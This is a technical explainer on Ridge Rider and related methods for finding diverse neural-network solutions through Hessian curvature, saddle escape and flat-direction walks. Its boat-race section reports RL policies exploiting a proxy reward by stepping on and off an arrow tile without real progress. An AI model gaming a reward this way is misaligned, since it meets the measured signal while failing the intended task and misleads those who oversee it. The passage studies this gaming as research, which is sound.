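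Whether this is worthwhile depends on how rare the wanted solution is. If one training run in 10,000 finds it, about four of 40,000 restarts should find it. The strongest evidence for using a directed search is the collage experiment, in which all 160 networks relied on the digit. But from 160 failures we can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1.9% of runs succeed.

### Accuracy for a given number of products

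Lorraine and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment to compare two ways of estimating the eigenvectors. Ridge Rider's method repeatedly estimates the most negative eigenvalue. Generalized Ridge Rider avoids this by using the largest eigenvalues of the optimiser's Jacobian, I − αH.

| Hessian-vector products | Accuracy with Ridge Rider's estimate | Accuracy with Generalized Ridge Rider's estimate |
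|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11% | 19% |
| 100,000 | 83% | 89% |
| 1,000,000 | 91% | 93% |

With 10,000 products, Ridge Rider's estimate is barely more accurate than guessing among ten digits. The newer estimate is more accurate at every number of products tested, but its lead shrinks from eight percentage points to two. Even with a million products, both are well below the accuracy that ordinary gradient training easily reaches.

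Lorraine and colleagues chose the task because it repeatedly requires accurate negative eigenvectors, so the table measures how efficiently each method follows an eigenvector. It does not show how many products a search needs to find a second kind of solution.

### Estimating curvature from episodes

Reinforcement learning adds another cost, because the program usually has to estimate the Hessian from episodes the agent has played. Changing the policy changes which episodes occur, and the second derivative must account for this. For a policy with one parameter, let R be the return of an episode, and let s and s′ be the first and second derivatives of the logarithm of the episode's probability. The second derivative of the expected return is the average of

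R(s² + s′).

Suppose an agent chooses a rewarded action with probability 0.2, controlled by a single softmax parameter, and the reward is 1. When it chooses that action, s is 0.8 and s′ is −0.16, so the episode contributes s² + s′ = 0.48. Other episodes contribute nothing, so the average is 0.096. The usual objective for estimating a policy gradient is the return times the log-probability. Differentiating it twice leaves out the s² term and gives an average of −0.032, which has the wrong sign.

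DiCE solves this problem with an objective that keeps all the necessary terms no matter how many times it is differentiated. Loaded DiCE, which Parker-Holder and colleagues used in their sampled trees, also lets researchers accept some bias to reduce noise. It relies on an estimate of the expected reward from each state, so they alternated between taking steps along the ridge and training that estimate.

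Correct estimates can still be very noisy. In an episode with T decisions, the derivative s typically grows like √T, and its square grows like T. If returns stay the same size, the number of episodes needed to keep the error constant grows like T for the gradient and T² for the Hessian. If episodes become ten times as long, estimating the Hessian therefore takes a hundred times as many episodes.

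Noise hides the smallest eigenvalues first. Suppose a policy has 10,000 parameters and each entry of the estimated Hessian has an independent error of about 0.001. By a standard result on random matrices, these errors spread the eigenvalues of perfectly flat directions between −0.2 and 0.2, so about half of those directions appear to have negative curvature. A single true curvature of −0.1 can't be distinguished from them, but one of −0.3 still stands out, at about −0.33, and its estimated eigenvector has an overlap of 0.94 with the true one. Halving the width of this range takes four times as many episodes. Errors from real episodes are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the problem.

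The sampled tree experiment allowed 100,000 steps and used 100 episodes for each estimate of the loss. If every step used new episodes, a search could play up to ten million of them. A tree of depth 6 has at most 64 leaves, which an agent could try one by one. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the method uses episodes efficiently.

### The reviewers' objection and their cheaper alternatives

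One NeurIPS reviewer of Parker-Holder and colleagues' paper called it unrealistic to compute the Hessian's spectrum at every step, because the computation time grows with the cube of the number of parameters. The reviewer also warned that the number of stored copies of the network could rise to the number of parameters. The approximate version largely avoids both problems because it uses Hessian-vector products instead of the full matrix and follows only a few eigenvectors. A copy of a million-parameter network and its eigenvector together take 8 megabytes, so the 36 copies for the second level of the search above would fit in 288 megabytes.

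Another reviewer doubted that the "tremendous expense" of finding the eigenvectors was justified in general, and still did after discussion with the other referees. Computing each Hessian-vector product efficiently does not answer this objection, because the search still needs millions of them. Nobody appears to have compared Ridge Rider on a neural network with random restarts that use the same amount of computation.

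The reviewers suggested three ways to save:

- **Random directions.** Choosing a direction at random and reversing it if it points uphill takes one gradient and no curvature, though such directions did much worse than eigenvectors in the published tests.
- **Blocking the steepest directions.** Gradient descent in the remaining directions needs only the lowest few eigenvectors. High-index saddle dynamics tracks the same kind of eigenvectors with about one product each per step. With three of them, a step would cost about seven gradients instead of 950.
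- **Recomputing eigenvectors rarely.** If they turn slowly, a program can use the same set for many steps and identify each path by its projections onto them.

The tree experiments support the third proposal, since eigenvectors fixed at the start of each ride did nearly as well as updated ones. Fixed eigenvectors failed on MNIST, but that experiment compared only continual updates with no updates. Updating every ten steps might have been enough.

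One experiment suggests that curvature information becomes useless quickly early in training. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026), Meterez, Nair and colleagues trained a language model with 150 million parameters and saved it after every tenth of the run. From each saved point, they trained a quadratic approximation of the loss with fixed curvature, and measured how long it predicted the real fall in loss to within 10%. With their largest batches, the approximation from the first saved point lasted for 0.3% of the run, or about nine steps. The one from the 90% point lasted for the full tenth of the run that they tested.

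Ridge Rider starts before training, so it may operate at the stage when reusing old eigenvectors saves the least computation. The comparison with Meterez and colleagues is indirect, because their approximation leaves out negative curvature and their optimiser follows gradients, not eigenvectors.

### How large a network can researchers now handle?

The size of the network is no longer the main obstacle. *HessFormer* (2025) estimates the distribution of Hessian eigenvalues for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek language model. Granziol and Juarev extended such estimates to about 100 billion parameters by spreading each Hessian-vector product over many processors. On a 32-billion-parameter model, their method took 22 seconds per product on eight GPUs, compared with 90 seconds for HessFormer, even though it used larger batches. The rest of the Lanczos calculation added less than 2% to the time.

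These studies estimate how many eigenvalues lie in each range, which is much easier than finding a particular eigenvector. *HessFormer* could run only ten Lanczos steps before ghost eigenvalues appeared, but argues that this should not matter much because averages over very large matrices are stable. That argument does not extend to a ridge, which is one specific direction. In the example above, Lanczos iteration could need about 110 products even with a fairly large eigengap.

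Treating each layer separately would make the problem smaller, but Granziol and Juarev found that approximations that ignore interactions between blocks of parameters can have errors as large as the Hessian itself and can produce poor directions.

Huang and colleagues came closer to a search by following flat directions in a vision transformer, an image classifier with 22 million parameters. Its full Hessian would take up 1.9 petabytes and take months to assemble, while a block of 64 vectors takes up 5.6 gigabytes. With 512 images on one GPU, a product took about a second and a step of their method took about a minute.

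Their task was easier than Ridge Rider's in two ways. First, they replaced the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues, so the flat directions lie at the low end of the spectrum. Second, they steered the transformer towards different internal representations by solving a system of linear equations. This weakens the steep components of the desired change and keeps the flat ones, without computing individual eigenvectors.

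At one second per product, a ride of 2,000 steps with Ridge Rider's MNIST settings would take 11 days on this transformer, and the 42-ride search would take about 15 months on one GPU. With a single update and shorter steps, a ride would take about a day, if one update were enough to stay on the eigenvector.

It might not be enough in the crowded parts of the spectrum. Meterez and colleagues used far more Lanczos steps than the studies of larger models and resolved eigenvalues spanning six orders of magnitude. They often found a group of large eigenvalues followed by a long power-law tail. The number in the group depends on the size of the model's vocabulary (8,192 text fragments). If the size of the k-th eigenvalue in the tail is proportional to 1/k, for example, the ten-thousandth differs from its neighbour by only 0.01%.

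## What happens when the starting point has no usable negative curvature?

Ridge Rider needs a starting point where the loss curves downwards in some direction. For supervised learning, Parker-Holder and colleagues suggest "initializing the network near zero". Whether this works depends on how many layers the network has.

It works for the two-weight loss discussed earlier, ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², which has a negative eigenvalue at the origin. With a third weight, the loss becomes

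½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)² = ½ − w₁w₂w₃ + ½(w₁w₂w₃)².

No term here has degree 2, so the Hessian at the origin is zero and no direction has negative curvature. But the loss can still fall. If all three weights equal t, the loss is ½(t³ − 1)², which drops from 0.5 at t = 0 to 0 at t = 1.

### Saddles that the Hessian cannot detect

A saddle without a negative eigenvalue is called a higher-order saddle, or a non-strict saddle in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (2021). *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) proves that every saddle has negative curvature in linear networks (those without nonlinear activation functions) with one hidden layer. In linear networks with more hidden layers, some saddles have none. Parker-Holder and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, so their results don't test the recipe on deeper networks.

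Starting near the origin instead of exactly on it restores a little negative curvature. At (0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the lowest eigenvalue of the three-weight loss is about −0.02, along (1, 1, 1). At (0.01, 0, 0) it is −0.01, along (0, 1, 1), and at (0, 0.01, 0) it is −0.01, along (1, 0, 1). A ride can start from such a point, but the small random displacement determines its direction, so two runs of the same search would assign the same fingerprint to different directions.

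Another option is to set only the first and last layers to zero. At (0, 1, 0), the gradient of the three-weight loss is zero and the eigenvalues are 1, −1 and 0, so there is again a direction of negative curvature. A larger network would have zero weights in the input and output layers and random weights between them. Exchanging hidden units would change this point, but relabelling the inputs and outputs would not, because it only exchanges zeros. The starting point would therefore still be symmetric between equivalent strategies, which matters more for finding different behaviour than symmetry between hidden units. Nobody appears to have tried this with Ridge Rider.

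Strict saddles with zero output can also arise without being deliberately constructed. Rowan (2025), in *Nonlinear Discretizations and Newton's Method*, trained small networks with Newton's method, which can converge to any kind of point where the gradient is zero. The method reliably converged to networks whose output was zero everywhere, and the Hessian's eigenvalues showed that these points were saddles. Training had failed, but a branching search could start from such points.

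### What replaces the eigenvectors

Near a higher-order saddle, the lowest-degree term that varies determines where gradient descent goes. For the three-weight loss, this term is −w₁w₂w₃. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, use it to define a substitute for eigenvectors. Let F be the leading term for a network with D layers of weights. An escape direction is a point ρ on the sphere of radius √D where

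∇F(ρ) = −sρ,

and the positive number s is its escape speed. At such a point, the steepest way down leads straight away from the origin, so F has no slope along the sphere. With two layers, F is ½θᵀHθ and the condition becomes Hρ = −sρ. The escape directions are then the eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues, and the speed is the size of the eigenvalue.

The three-weight loss has four escape directions, all with speed 1: (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Unlike eigenvectors, they are not at right angles to one another, and each gives one branch instead of two because the loss rises in the opposite direction. Branching among them would be useless here, because the product of the weights is positive along all four and the model computes the same function.

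Escape also becomes much slower with depth. If D equal weights w follow the leading term downhill, w grows at the rate w^(D−1). The table gives the time w takes to reach 1.

| Layers of weights | Starting at 0.1 | Starting at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 999 |
| 4 | 49.5 | 500,000 |

*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* proves a similar law for networks with smooth activation functions and a single output. The escape time depends on the number r of layers that start at a small size ε, not on the total depth. It is constant for r = 1, proportional to log(1/ε) for r = 2, and proportional to ε^−(r−2) for r of 3 or more. Starting with only two small layers therefore avoids both the long delay and the lack of negative curvature.

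### Nearly rank-one layers in ReLU networks

With ReLU units, the loss has a kink at the origin, so the Hessian may not exist there. The definition of an escape direction still applies, because doubling all the weights multiplies the leading term by 2^D.

Bantzis and colleagues proved that the later layers are nearly rank one in the fastest escape direction. A rank-one weight matrix responds to a single pattern in its inputs. In general, a matrix's singular values measure the strengths of its separate patterns. The theorem bounds the share of the squared singular values in layer ℓ that lies outside the largest one by

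8c / (√ℓ − c), for ℓ > c².

The constant c equals q√(2 ln q), where q is the size of the inputs times the size of the loss gradient at zero output, divided by the escape speed. Since q is at least 1, c can be small, but often it is not. If q is 2, c is about 2.35, and the bound falls below 100% only after about layer 450.

The evidence for ordinary depths is therefore experimental. Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer ReLU network on MNIST from small weights. After the network left the first saddle, every layer had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. A second dominant value appeared towards the end of training.

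The fastest direction may not have rank one in the early layers. In one example, eight points lie evenly around a circle and their labels alternate between 1 and −1. For a three-layer network, the fastest direction with rank one in every layer has speed 0.414, but a direction with rank two in the first layer has speed 0.5.

### Training from saddle to saddle

Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, studied ordinary gradient descent started closer and closer to the origin. The network first behaves as though each hidden layer had only one unit. It approaches the best fit it can reach in this form, which is usually another saddle. They conjecture that it then leaves that saddle behaving like a network with two units per layer, then three, until it fits the data. They proved only the first stage, with probability 1 for up to three layers and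 at least ½ for more.

In one experiment, a four-layer linear network was trained to fill in the missing entries of a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3. The loss plateaued three times, once for each saddle. This preference for low rank can improve generalisation. When networks were trained on 20% of the entries of a 30 × 30 matrix of rank 1, those with small initial weights recovered the rest almost perfectly, while those with large initial weights did no better than guessing zero for every entry.

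Zhang and colleagues extend this account to convolutional and attention-based networks. The solution's complexity is then the number of hidden neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads it needs.

The later saddles would also cause trouble for Ridge Rider. Take two separate chains of three weights, with the loss

½(a₁a₂a₃ − 1)² + ½(b₁b₂b₃ − ½)².

Suppose the first chain has learned its pattern, so that all its weights are 1, while the second chain's weights are still zero. The loss is 0.125, and the Hessian has one eigenvalue of 3 and five of zero. Two of the zeros correspond to truly flat directions, which rescale the first chain's weights without changing their product. The other three correspond to the second chain's weights, b₁, b₂ and b₃, and the loss can fall to zero if these grow together. Both kinds of direction have zero curvature, so the Hessian does not show which ones can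 lower the loss. A search that ends a route when no negative eigenvalue remains would record this saddle as a finished solution.

Jacot and colleagues found the same structure in deep linear networks. Gradient descent can leave the second saddle only through directions of zero curvature. *Only Strict Saddles in the Energy Landscape of Predictive Coding Networks?* (2024) cites studies in which stochastic gradient descent converged to higher-order saddles, so ordinary training can also get stuck at such points.

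*The Accuracy Well* (2026) shows that in linear networks with three or more layers, the correct classifier can form while the outputs are still tiny. The predicted class depends on which output is largest, so the network can be accurate while the loss is still nearly flat. A search that ranks its branches by loss would miss this progress.

### Can a search branch among escape directions?

A starting point can have far more escape directions than its Hessian has perpendicular eigenvectors. The two-chain loss has three escape directions at the origin, not counting sign flips. The first chain can grow alone at speed 1, the second can grow alone at speed 0.5, or both can grow together at speed 0.447, with b twice as large as a. With k chains of different strengths, there are 2ᵏ − 1 of these directions. A model with 20 chains therefore has over a million, but it has only 60 weights, so its Hessian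 can have at most 60 perpendicular eigenvectors.

Most directions out of the saddle are unstable. The first chain leaves the saddle before the second if b starts slightly less than twice as large as a, and after it if b starts slightly more than twice as large. Only the k directions in which a single chain grows attract nearby runs.

This makes random restarts more useful than at a strict saddle. In the earlier calculation, with curvatures of −1 and −0.5, the second direction dominated in only about 0.6% of runs, and starting closer to the saddle made this rarer. Here it dominates whenever b starts more than twice as large as a, which happens in about 30% of runs if both are positive and the starting direction is random. Starting closer to the saddle doesn't change that figure, because it slows the growth of both chains by the same factor.

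Fully connected networks, at least linear ones, lack this variety at the first saddle. A hidden unit that carries a weak pattern can also pick up the strongest one, so the weaker directions become unstable. Jacot and colleagues proved that if one pattern is strictly the strongest, gradient descent escapes along a unique path, apart from rotations of the hidden layers, which don't affect the output. A search could still force a copy along a weaker pattern, as Ridge Rider does with its second and third eigenvectors.

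In the networks that *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* covers, even that choice disappears when there is only one output. The target may have several features, but they all contribute to one growing signal. The data fix their proportions in advance, and the initial weights barely affect them. Different solutions could still separate later, but the theory covers only the first escape.

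The circle example is more promising. Each of its best rank-one directions points a hidden unit at a different one of the eight data points, so the resulting networks compute different functions. When Bantzis and colleagues ran gradient descent on the sphere from random starts, only some runs found the faster rank-two direction, and wider networks found it more often.

This procedure could serve as the first step of a branching search. It needs only gradients, so each step would take far less computation than updating an eigenvector. However, it finds only directions that attract gradient descent, and ordinary training from small weights can also find those. Reaching the other directions would require something like high-index saddle dynamics on the sphere.

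There is also no counterpart to Lanczos iteration that reliably finds the fastest escape direction. Bantzis and colleagues point out that finding this direction is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks, so no known method solves every case efficiently. No published method appears to branch among escape directions, and nobody seems to know how many a typical deep network has or how many lead to different behaviour.

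### Rewards that need a long run of correct choices

In reinforcement learning, negative curvature can exist but be too small to detect. Suppose an agent makes k choices between left and right and receives a reward of 1 only if all of them are correct. Each choice has one parameter, which sets the probability pᵢ of choosing correctly, and the expected return is p₁p₂…pₖ. Under the uniform policy, where every pᵢ is ½, the most negative eigenvalue of the loss is

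−(k − 1)/4 × 2⁻ᵏ.

For k = 20, this is about −0.0000045. The gradient is also tiny, with a length of about 0.0000021, but it isn't zero.

If all-left and all-right both earn the reward, the uniform policy becomes a saddle point. The gradient is zero, the lowest eigenvalue is about −0.0000091, and the two opposite directions along its eigenvector lead to the two solutions. Ridge Rider was designed for this kind of problem. With exact derivatives it would do well, because its steps have a fixed length however small the curvature is. About 132 steps of 0.1 would raise each probability to 0.95, where gradient descent could take over. Gradient descent starting near the saddle, with a step size of 0.1, would need about 765,000 steps just to double its distance from the saddle.

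Sampling removes this advantage. With one correct sequence, a random agent succeeds about once in a million episodes. Failed episodes have zero return and contribute nothing to the usual estimators, so a batch of 100 episodes gives an estimated Hessian of exactly zero about 9,999 times out of 10,000. The sampled tree experiment could have used ten million episodes, which would contain about ten successes.

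One successful episode is enough to find the right eigenvector, because its contribution to the estimated Hessian is a positive multiple of the true Hessian. But that episode also contains a winning sequence, which the agent could repeat. The decision trees avoided this problem because rewards were common.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves a more general result for a chain of H + 2 states, each with four actions, only one of which leads towards the reward. If the agent chooses that action less than a quarter of the time in every state, all derivatives of the return up to an order of about H/(40 log 2H) are at most (1/3)^(H/4). This guarantee covers second derivatives only for chains of about 900 states or more, but the calculation above shows that curvature can become undetectable after 20 choices. Higher derivatives don't help either, because many orders are tiny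 at once in a long chain, whereas the third derivative in the three-weight network was large enough to show the way down.

Rewards for intermediate steps don't always solve the problem. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a chain in which the probability of the best action in a later state keeps falling until the agent has nearly learned the best action in an earlier state. The delay grows at least geometrically along the chain, even with exact gradients.

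*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) also proves that the gradient vanishes when reward is rare, but it assumes reward is rare under every stochastic policy. The 20-choice problem doesn't fit this assumption, because an agent that makes each choice correctly 99% of the time succeeds in 82% of episodes. Its gradient vanishes near the uniform policy, where Ridge Rider starts, but becomes useful closer to the solution.

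Exploration methods can cross this region without relying on the slope or curvature of the original return. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* notes that established algorithms for small problems solve the chain with a number of samples that grows polynomially with its length. *MADE* (2021) adds a bonus for visiting states and actions that the agent has rarely tried. On the same chain, with exact gradients, it quickly reached the best policy and outperformed bonuses for random behaviour. Such a bonus changes the loss, so a branching search that used it would follow the curvature of the combined objective. The search might then separate routes by where they explore instead of by how they earn the reward.

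## Which alternatives does the search miss, and why?

A loss with two parameters is enough to show how much the starting point matters. Take

L(x, y) = ¼(x² − 1)² + (1/9)y²(y − 3)².

The loss is zero at four minima, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 3) and (−1, 3). At the origin, the slope is zero and the curvature is −1 along x and 2 along y. Branching there sends one copy to (1, 0) and another to (−1, 0), which are mirror images. No copy reaches y = 3, because the loss rises in that direction. At (0, 1.5), both curvatures are −1, and the search can reach all four minima, for example by moving along y first and then branching along x.

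Which of these points Ridge Rider would use depends on how we choose the starting point. The loss stays the same when −x replaces x and when 3 − y replaces y. Only (0, 1.5) stays fixed under both symmetries, so it fits the formal definition of the maximally invariant saddle. It is a maximum, but the method accepts maxima. For neural networks, Parker-Holder and colleagues suggest starting near zero, which would select the origin here.

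In this example, the search from the origin misses only mirror images of the solutions it finds. Multiplying the first term by 1 + y² removes the second symmetry but keeps the four minima. The curvatures at (±1, 0) are still 2 and 2, but those at (±1, 3) become 20 and 2, so the two pairs are now different kinds of solution. The remaining symmetry, which replaces x with −x, fixes every point on the line x = 0, and the origin is the only point on that line with zero gradient. The definition therefore makes the origin the starting point, and the search never finds the minima at (±1, 3). The saddle at (1, 1.5) leads to both kinds, but it doesn't qualify as a starting point because the symmetry moves it to (−1, 1.5).

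| Loss | Starting point | Curvature along x and y | Minima within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 0) | −1 and 2 | (±1, 0) |
| Original | (0, 1.5) | −1 and −1 | All four |
| With the factor 1 + y² | (0, 0) | −1 and 2.5 | (±1, 0) |
| With the factor 1 + y² | (1, 1.5) | 6.5 and −1 | (1, 0) and (1, 3) |

Random restarts work well on this example. On the original loss, gradient descent with small steps ends at y = 3 whenever y starts above 1.5, so it reaches that point from half of all starts with y between −1 and 4.

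### Reachability by descent

The search can find a solution only if it is reachable by descent from the chosen starting point, meaning that some path leads there without the loss ever rising. The solution does not have to break a symmetry, although people often say it does. No symmetry needs to connect the different rewarding ends of a decision tree, and the direction towards the 0.6 lever keeps every symmetry of the lever game.

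In both versions of the example, every path from the origin to y = 3 crosses the line y = 1.5, where the loss is at least 0.5625. The loss at the origin is only 0.25, so a method that only descends can't cross that line, whichever directions it follows. In practice, a long step could jump over the barrier, and a ride that starts on a slope can climb unless the stopping rule ends it when the loss rises.

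The search can miss a solution even when a descending path leads to it. Ridge Rider tries only eigenvectors, and often only the few with the most negative curvature. It can also miss a way down when the Hessian is zero or the reward is very rare. High-index saddle dynamics can search upward, so it isn't limited to descent. For example, a search that starts at (1, 0) can climb to the saddle at (1, 1.5) and then descend to (1, 3).

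Symmetry can also restrict a route after the ride ends. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent with extremely small steps never separates hidden units that start identical. If a ride changes two identical units by the same amount, later training keeps them identical, and the network behaves as though it had one unit fewer. The network can then reach a solution that needs two different units only if another ride or a rounding error makes them differ.

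### Many copies of one network

The search can also return the same solution many times. If a network has 128 different hidden units, as the one in the MNIST experiment could have, exchanging them gives about 4 × 10²¹⁵ points in parameter space that compute the same function.

*Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) constructs paths between these copies of the minimum through points where the weights of two units coincide, and finds that some of these points are saddles of index 1. Its lower bound implies that a single layer of 128 units has at least 63 times as many such points as copies. A search that branches at one of these saddles can end up with the same network twice.

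One remedy is to keep only one copy from each set, for instance by always listing the hidden units in a fixed order. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* reviews such methods and explains why they can miss duplicates in ReLU networks. A unit that computes max(0, ax + b) outputs zero everywhere if a and b are both 0, and also if a is 0 and b is −1, but no exchange or rescaling turns one setting into the other.

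Comparing the networks' outputs would catch that case, but the result depends on which inputs are used. On ordinary collages, for example, a network that reads the clothing gives the same outputs as one that reads the digit, so a program would discard the first as a duplicate.

### Solutions that share a valley

Whether barriers separate solutions depends partly on the size of the network. Suppose a network with three hidden units can fit the data perfectly, no smaller one can, and its solution is unique apart from the order of the units, so there are six isolated minima. Şimşek and colleagues show that adding a fourth unit joins them into one connected set made of 60 flat pieces. A path between different orders starts with the fourth unit's output weight at zero and changes its input weights to match those of another unit. It then gradually shifts that unit's output weight to the fourth.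 The network's function stays the same throughout, and the unit that lost its output weight becomes the spare.

That valley contains only copies, but a valley can also contain solutions that behave differently. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in training both inputs always equal the label, which is 1 or −1. The loss is

½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)²,

which is zero everywhere on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1. At (1, 0) the model uses only the first input, and at (0, 1) only the second. The two models agree on all the training data and disagree whenever the inputs differ.

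Ridge Rider would find only one point in this valley. Exchanging the inputs is a symmetry, so the search starts where w₁ = w₂ and the gradient is smallest, at (0.5, 0.5). This point is already a minimum, with curvatures of 2 and 0, so the search has no negative-curvature direction to follow. Random restarts would do better here as well, because gradient descent never changes the difference w₁ − w₂, so a start with a large difference leads to a solution with the same difference.

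*PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space* (2026) states that the loss has no slope along any direction that leaves all of a network's predictions unchanged, but that moving along a flat direction can still change the predictions.

### Hessian Null Space Continuation

Hessian Null Space Continuation, the method Huang and colleagues introduced, explores such a valley from a network that has already finished training, which they call the anchor. It works as follows:

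1. Record the anchor's outputs on a sample of inputs, called the probe set.
2. Define a new loss, half the average squared difference between the current outputs and the recorded ones, and find its flat directions.
3. Move the parameters a short way along a flat direction.
4. Take a few gradient steps on the new loss to restore the outputs.
5. If the loss is still above a set limit, undo the move, shorten the step and find the flat directions again. Otherwise continue from the new point.

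Step 4 is necessary because a flat direction is flat only near the starting point. Take a model whose output is the product uv, with u = v = 1. The flat direction is (1, −1), but moving to (1.1, 0.9) lowers the output from 1 to 0.99. One gradient step of size 0.5 brings the output back to about 1.0001.

The method preserves outputs instead of the training loss because training usually stops before the gradient is exactly zero. In a small memory network, the training loss still sloped along some of its flat directions, and following the worst of these for 300 steps raised the loss roughly tenfold. A walk that preserved the outputs kept the loss within 10% of its original value.

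In the same experiment, the Hessian of the training loss had several hundred negative eigenvalues out of 4,611 at each of the four trained networks that the researchers examined. Ridge Rider's stopping condition, that no negative eigenvalue remains, would not have been met at any of them. The researchers didn't test whether branching at these points would lead to different solutions.

A user can leave the direction of the walk to chance or steer it towards any property φ with a gradient. The steered direction is

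d = (I + H/μ)⁻¹∇φ,

where H is the Hessian of the output-matching loss and μ sets how flat a direction has to be. The formula divides the component of ∇φ along each eigenvector by 1 + λ/μ, where λ is the eigenvalue. In the model with two inputs, suppose that we want to increase w₁ from the point (0.5, 0.5), so ∇φ is (1, 0). With μ = 0.02, the component along the steep direction shrinks by a factor of 101, and d is about (0.505, −0.495). The walk therefore follows the valley towards (1, 0), where the model uses only the first input.

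*Engineering flexible machine learning systems by traversing functionally-invariant paths* (2022) describes an earlier method that also moves a trained network through parameter space to meet a second objective while keeping its outputs nearly the same.

### How different the nearby networks are

Huang and colleagues first tested the method on recurrent networks, which update an internal state at each time step. The task was to remember the latest nonzero signal on each of three channels, which gives eight possible memories. The trained networks stored each memory as a fixed point, a state that doesn't change when there is no input. After an undirected walk, the fixed points had disappeared. The network instead kept each memory in a separate region of its state space, where its activity kept changing but its output did not.

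Ten networks trained from new random seeds all had internal representations close to the anchor's, while steered walks found representations much further away. When the researchers resumed ordinary training from the ends of these walks, the networks settled near those endpoints and did not return to the anchor. Training can therefore stay in these alternative solutions, even though it rarely finds them from a fresh start.

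In the vision transformer, a walk changed the weights by only 1.3% but left the internal representation less similar to the original than an untrained network's representation is. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, fell by less than 1%. Such experiments show that one input–output function can have many implementations. They are weaker evidence of varied behaviour, because the method is designed to keep the outputs the same.

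### Different policies with the same return

Reinforcement learning leaves more room for differences in behaviour, because several policies can earn the same return. Huang and colleagues therefore preserve an estimate of the return instead of the outputs. They record N actions from the original policy and compute

(1/N) Σ Aᵢ π(aᵢ|sᵢ)/π₀(aᵢ|sᵢ),

where π₀ and π are the probabilities that the original and new policies assign to action aᵢ in state sᵢ. The advantage Aᵢ measures how much better the action turned out than expected. The walk keeps this estimate steady while steering the action probabilities as far as possible from the original ones. The researchers collect new episodes every few steps, because a changed policy visits different states.

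In one task, a simulated fly had to find the source of an odour in a turbulent wind. Under the original policy, the fly headed upwind when it detected the odour and swept from side to side after losing it. Under the alternative, it moved to the edge of the plume and followed it smoothly. Over 240 starting conditions shared by both policies, the fly swept less often and stayed further from the centre of the plume under the alternative, which achieved a similar return.

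The alternative also did better than the original in conditions absent from training, although the walk wasn't designed to achieve this. When the wind turned by 45 degrees, the alternative reached the source more than twice as often. In sparse odour or noisy wind, it succeeded in some episodes, while the original failed in all of them. These results come from a walk that began at a single trained policy. By step 20, the success rate had collapsed in all conditions, so a user has to keep measuring the real return and stop the walk before that happens.

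On the four-legged robot, the return also stayed level, but the walk changed the rhythm of the legs and how the robot failed. The original policy stood still for the whole episode from five of 30 starting states. The alternative got stuck less often but sometimes reared up so far that the simulator ended the episode. An average return would not show that the two policies fail differently.

### The boat race

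The clearest example of unintended behaviour comes from the boat race, a small grid game. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced it in a collection where each game has a visible reward, also called the proxy reward, and a performance score hidden from the agent. In the boat race, the agent should travel clockwise around a track, and the hidden score measures its net clockwise progress. The agent gets 3 points for entering an arrow tile in the clockwise direction and loses 1 for every move. It can exploit this reward by stepping on and off the same arrow.

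Policies trained on the proxy reward find the exploit on their own, so Huang and colleagues trained ten policies on the hidden score instead. All ten learned to go round the track. From each policy, the researchers then ran a walk that preserved the proxy return and made the actions as different as possible. The three endpoints that differed most from their original policies had switched to the exploit, keeping the proxy reward but making no net progress.

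The proxy reward allows this because of the track's layout. The track has eight tiles, which alternate between arrows and corners. An agent on an arrow tile can move forward to the next corner and then onto the next arrow, which takes two moves and earns 3 points. It can also step back to the previous corner and enter the same arrow again, which also takes two moves and earns 3 points. The proxy reward is therefore the same for going forward and going back at each of the four arrows.

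This gives 16 deterministic policies that earn the maximum proxy reward. Only the one that goes forward at all four arrows completes laps. The other 15 eventually reach an arrow where they step back, and they stay there. Choosing at random between the two moves earns the same reward, so a valley connects all 16 policies. Once a policy has learned to move forward from the corners, the choice at the arrows has no curvature, so Ridge Rider would have no negative-curvature direction there to branch along.

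Seven of the ten walks did not end at the exploit, even though a method that follows flat directions is well suited to this problem. If later walks missed it independently and at the same rate, five walks would all miss it about 17% of the time. With only ten walks, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

### The limits of a local walk

The method cannot find solutions outside the valley where it starts. From (1, 0) in the first example, it has no flat direction to follow and would never find (1, 3). Huang and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they ran walks from ten trained memory networks. Every walk stayed closer in parameter space to its own starting network than to any of the others.

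Flatness is also a matter of degree. In the memory networks, the eigenvalues fell smoothly over nine orders of magnitude, with no gap between steep and flat directions. About 96% of directions counted as flat when the limit was one thousandth of the largest eigenvalue, and 37% when it was one ten-millionth. A higher limit lets the walk move faster but makes it harder to preserve the outputs.

The method also preserves behaviour only on the inputs it samples, and how well this carries over to other inputs depends on what it holds fixed. In one test on the vision transformer, the researchers compared three choices of what to hold fixed, using 512 images with 1,000 possible labels, after walks that changed the internal representation by the same amount.

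| What the walk preserves | Numbers held fixed | Share of predictions unchanged on the 512 images |
|---|---|---|
| Every output for every image | 512,000 | 99.3% |
| The loss on each image | 512 | 87.5% |
| The average loss | 1 | 79.3% |

Preserving only the average loss lets the network make new errors on some images if it improves on others. Keeping the estimated return steady is a similarly loose constraint. The walk can therefore find new strategies, but a steady estimate is weak evidence about performance in any particular situation.

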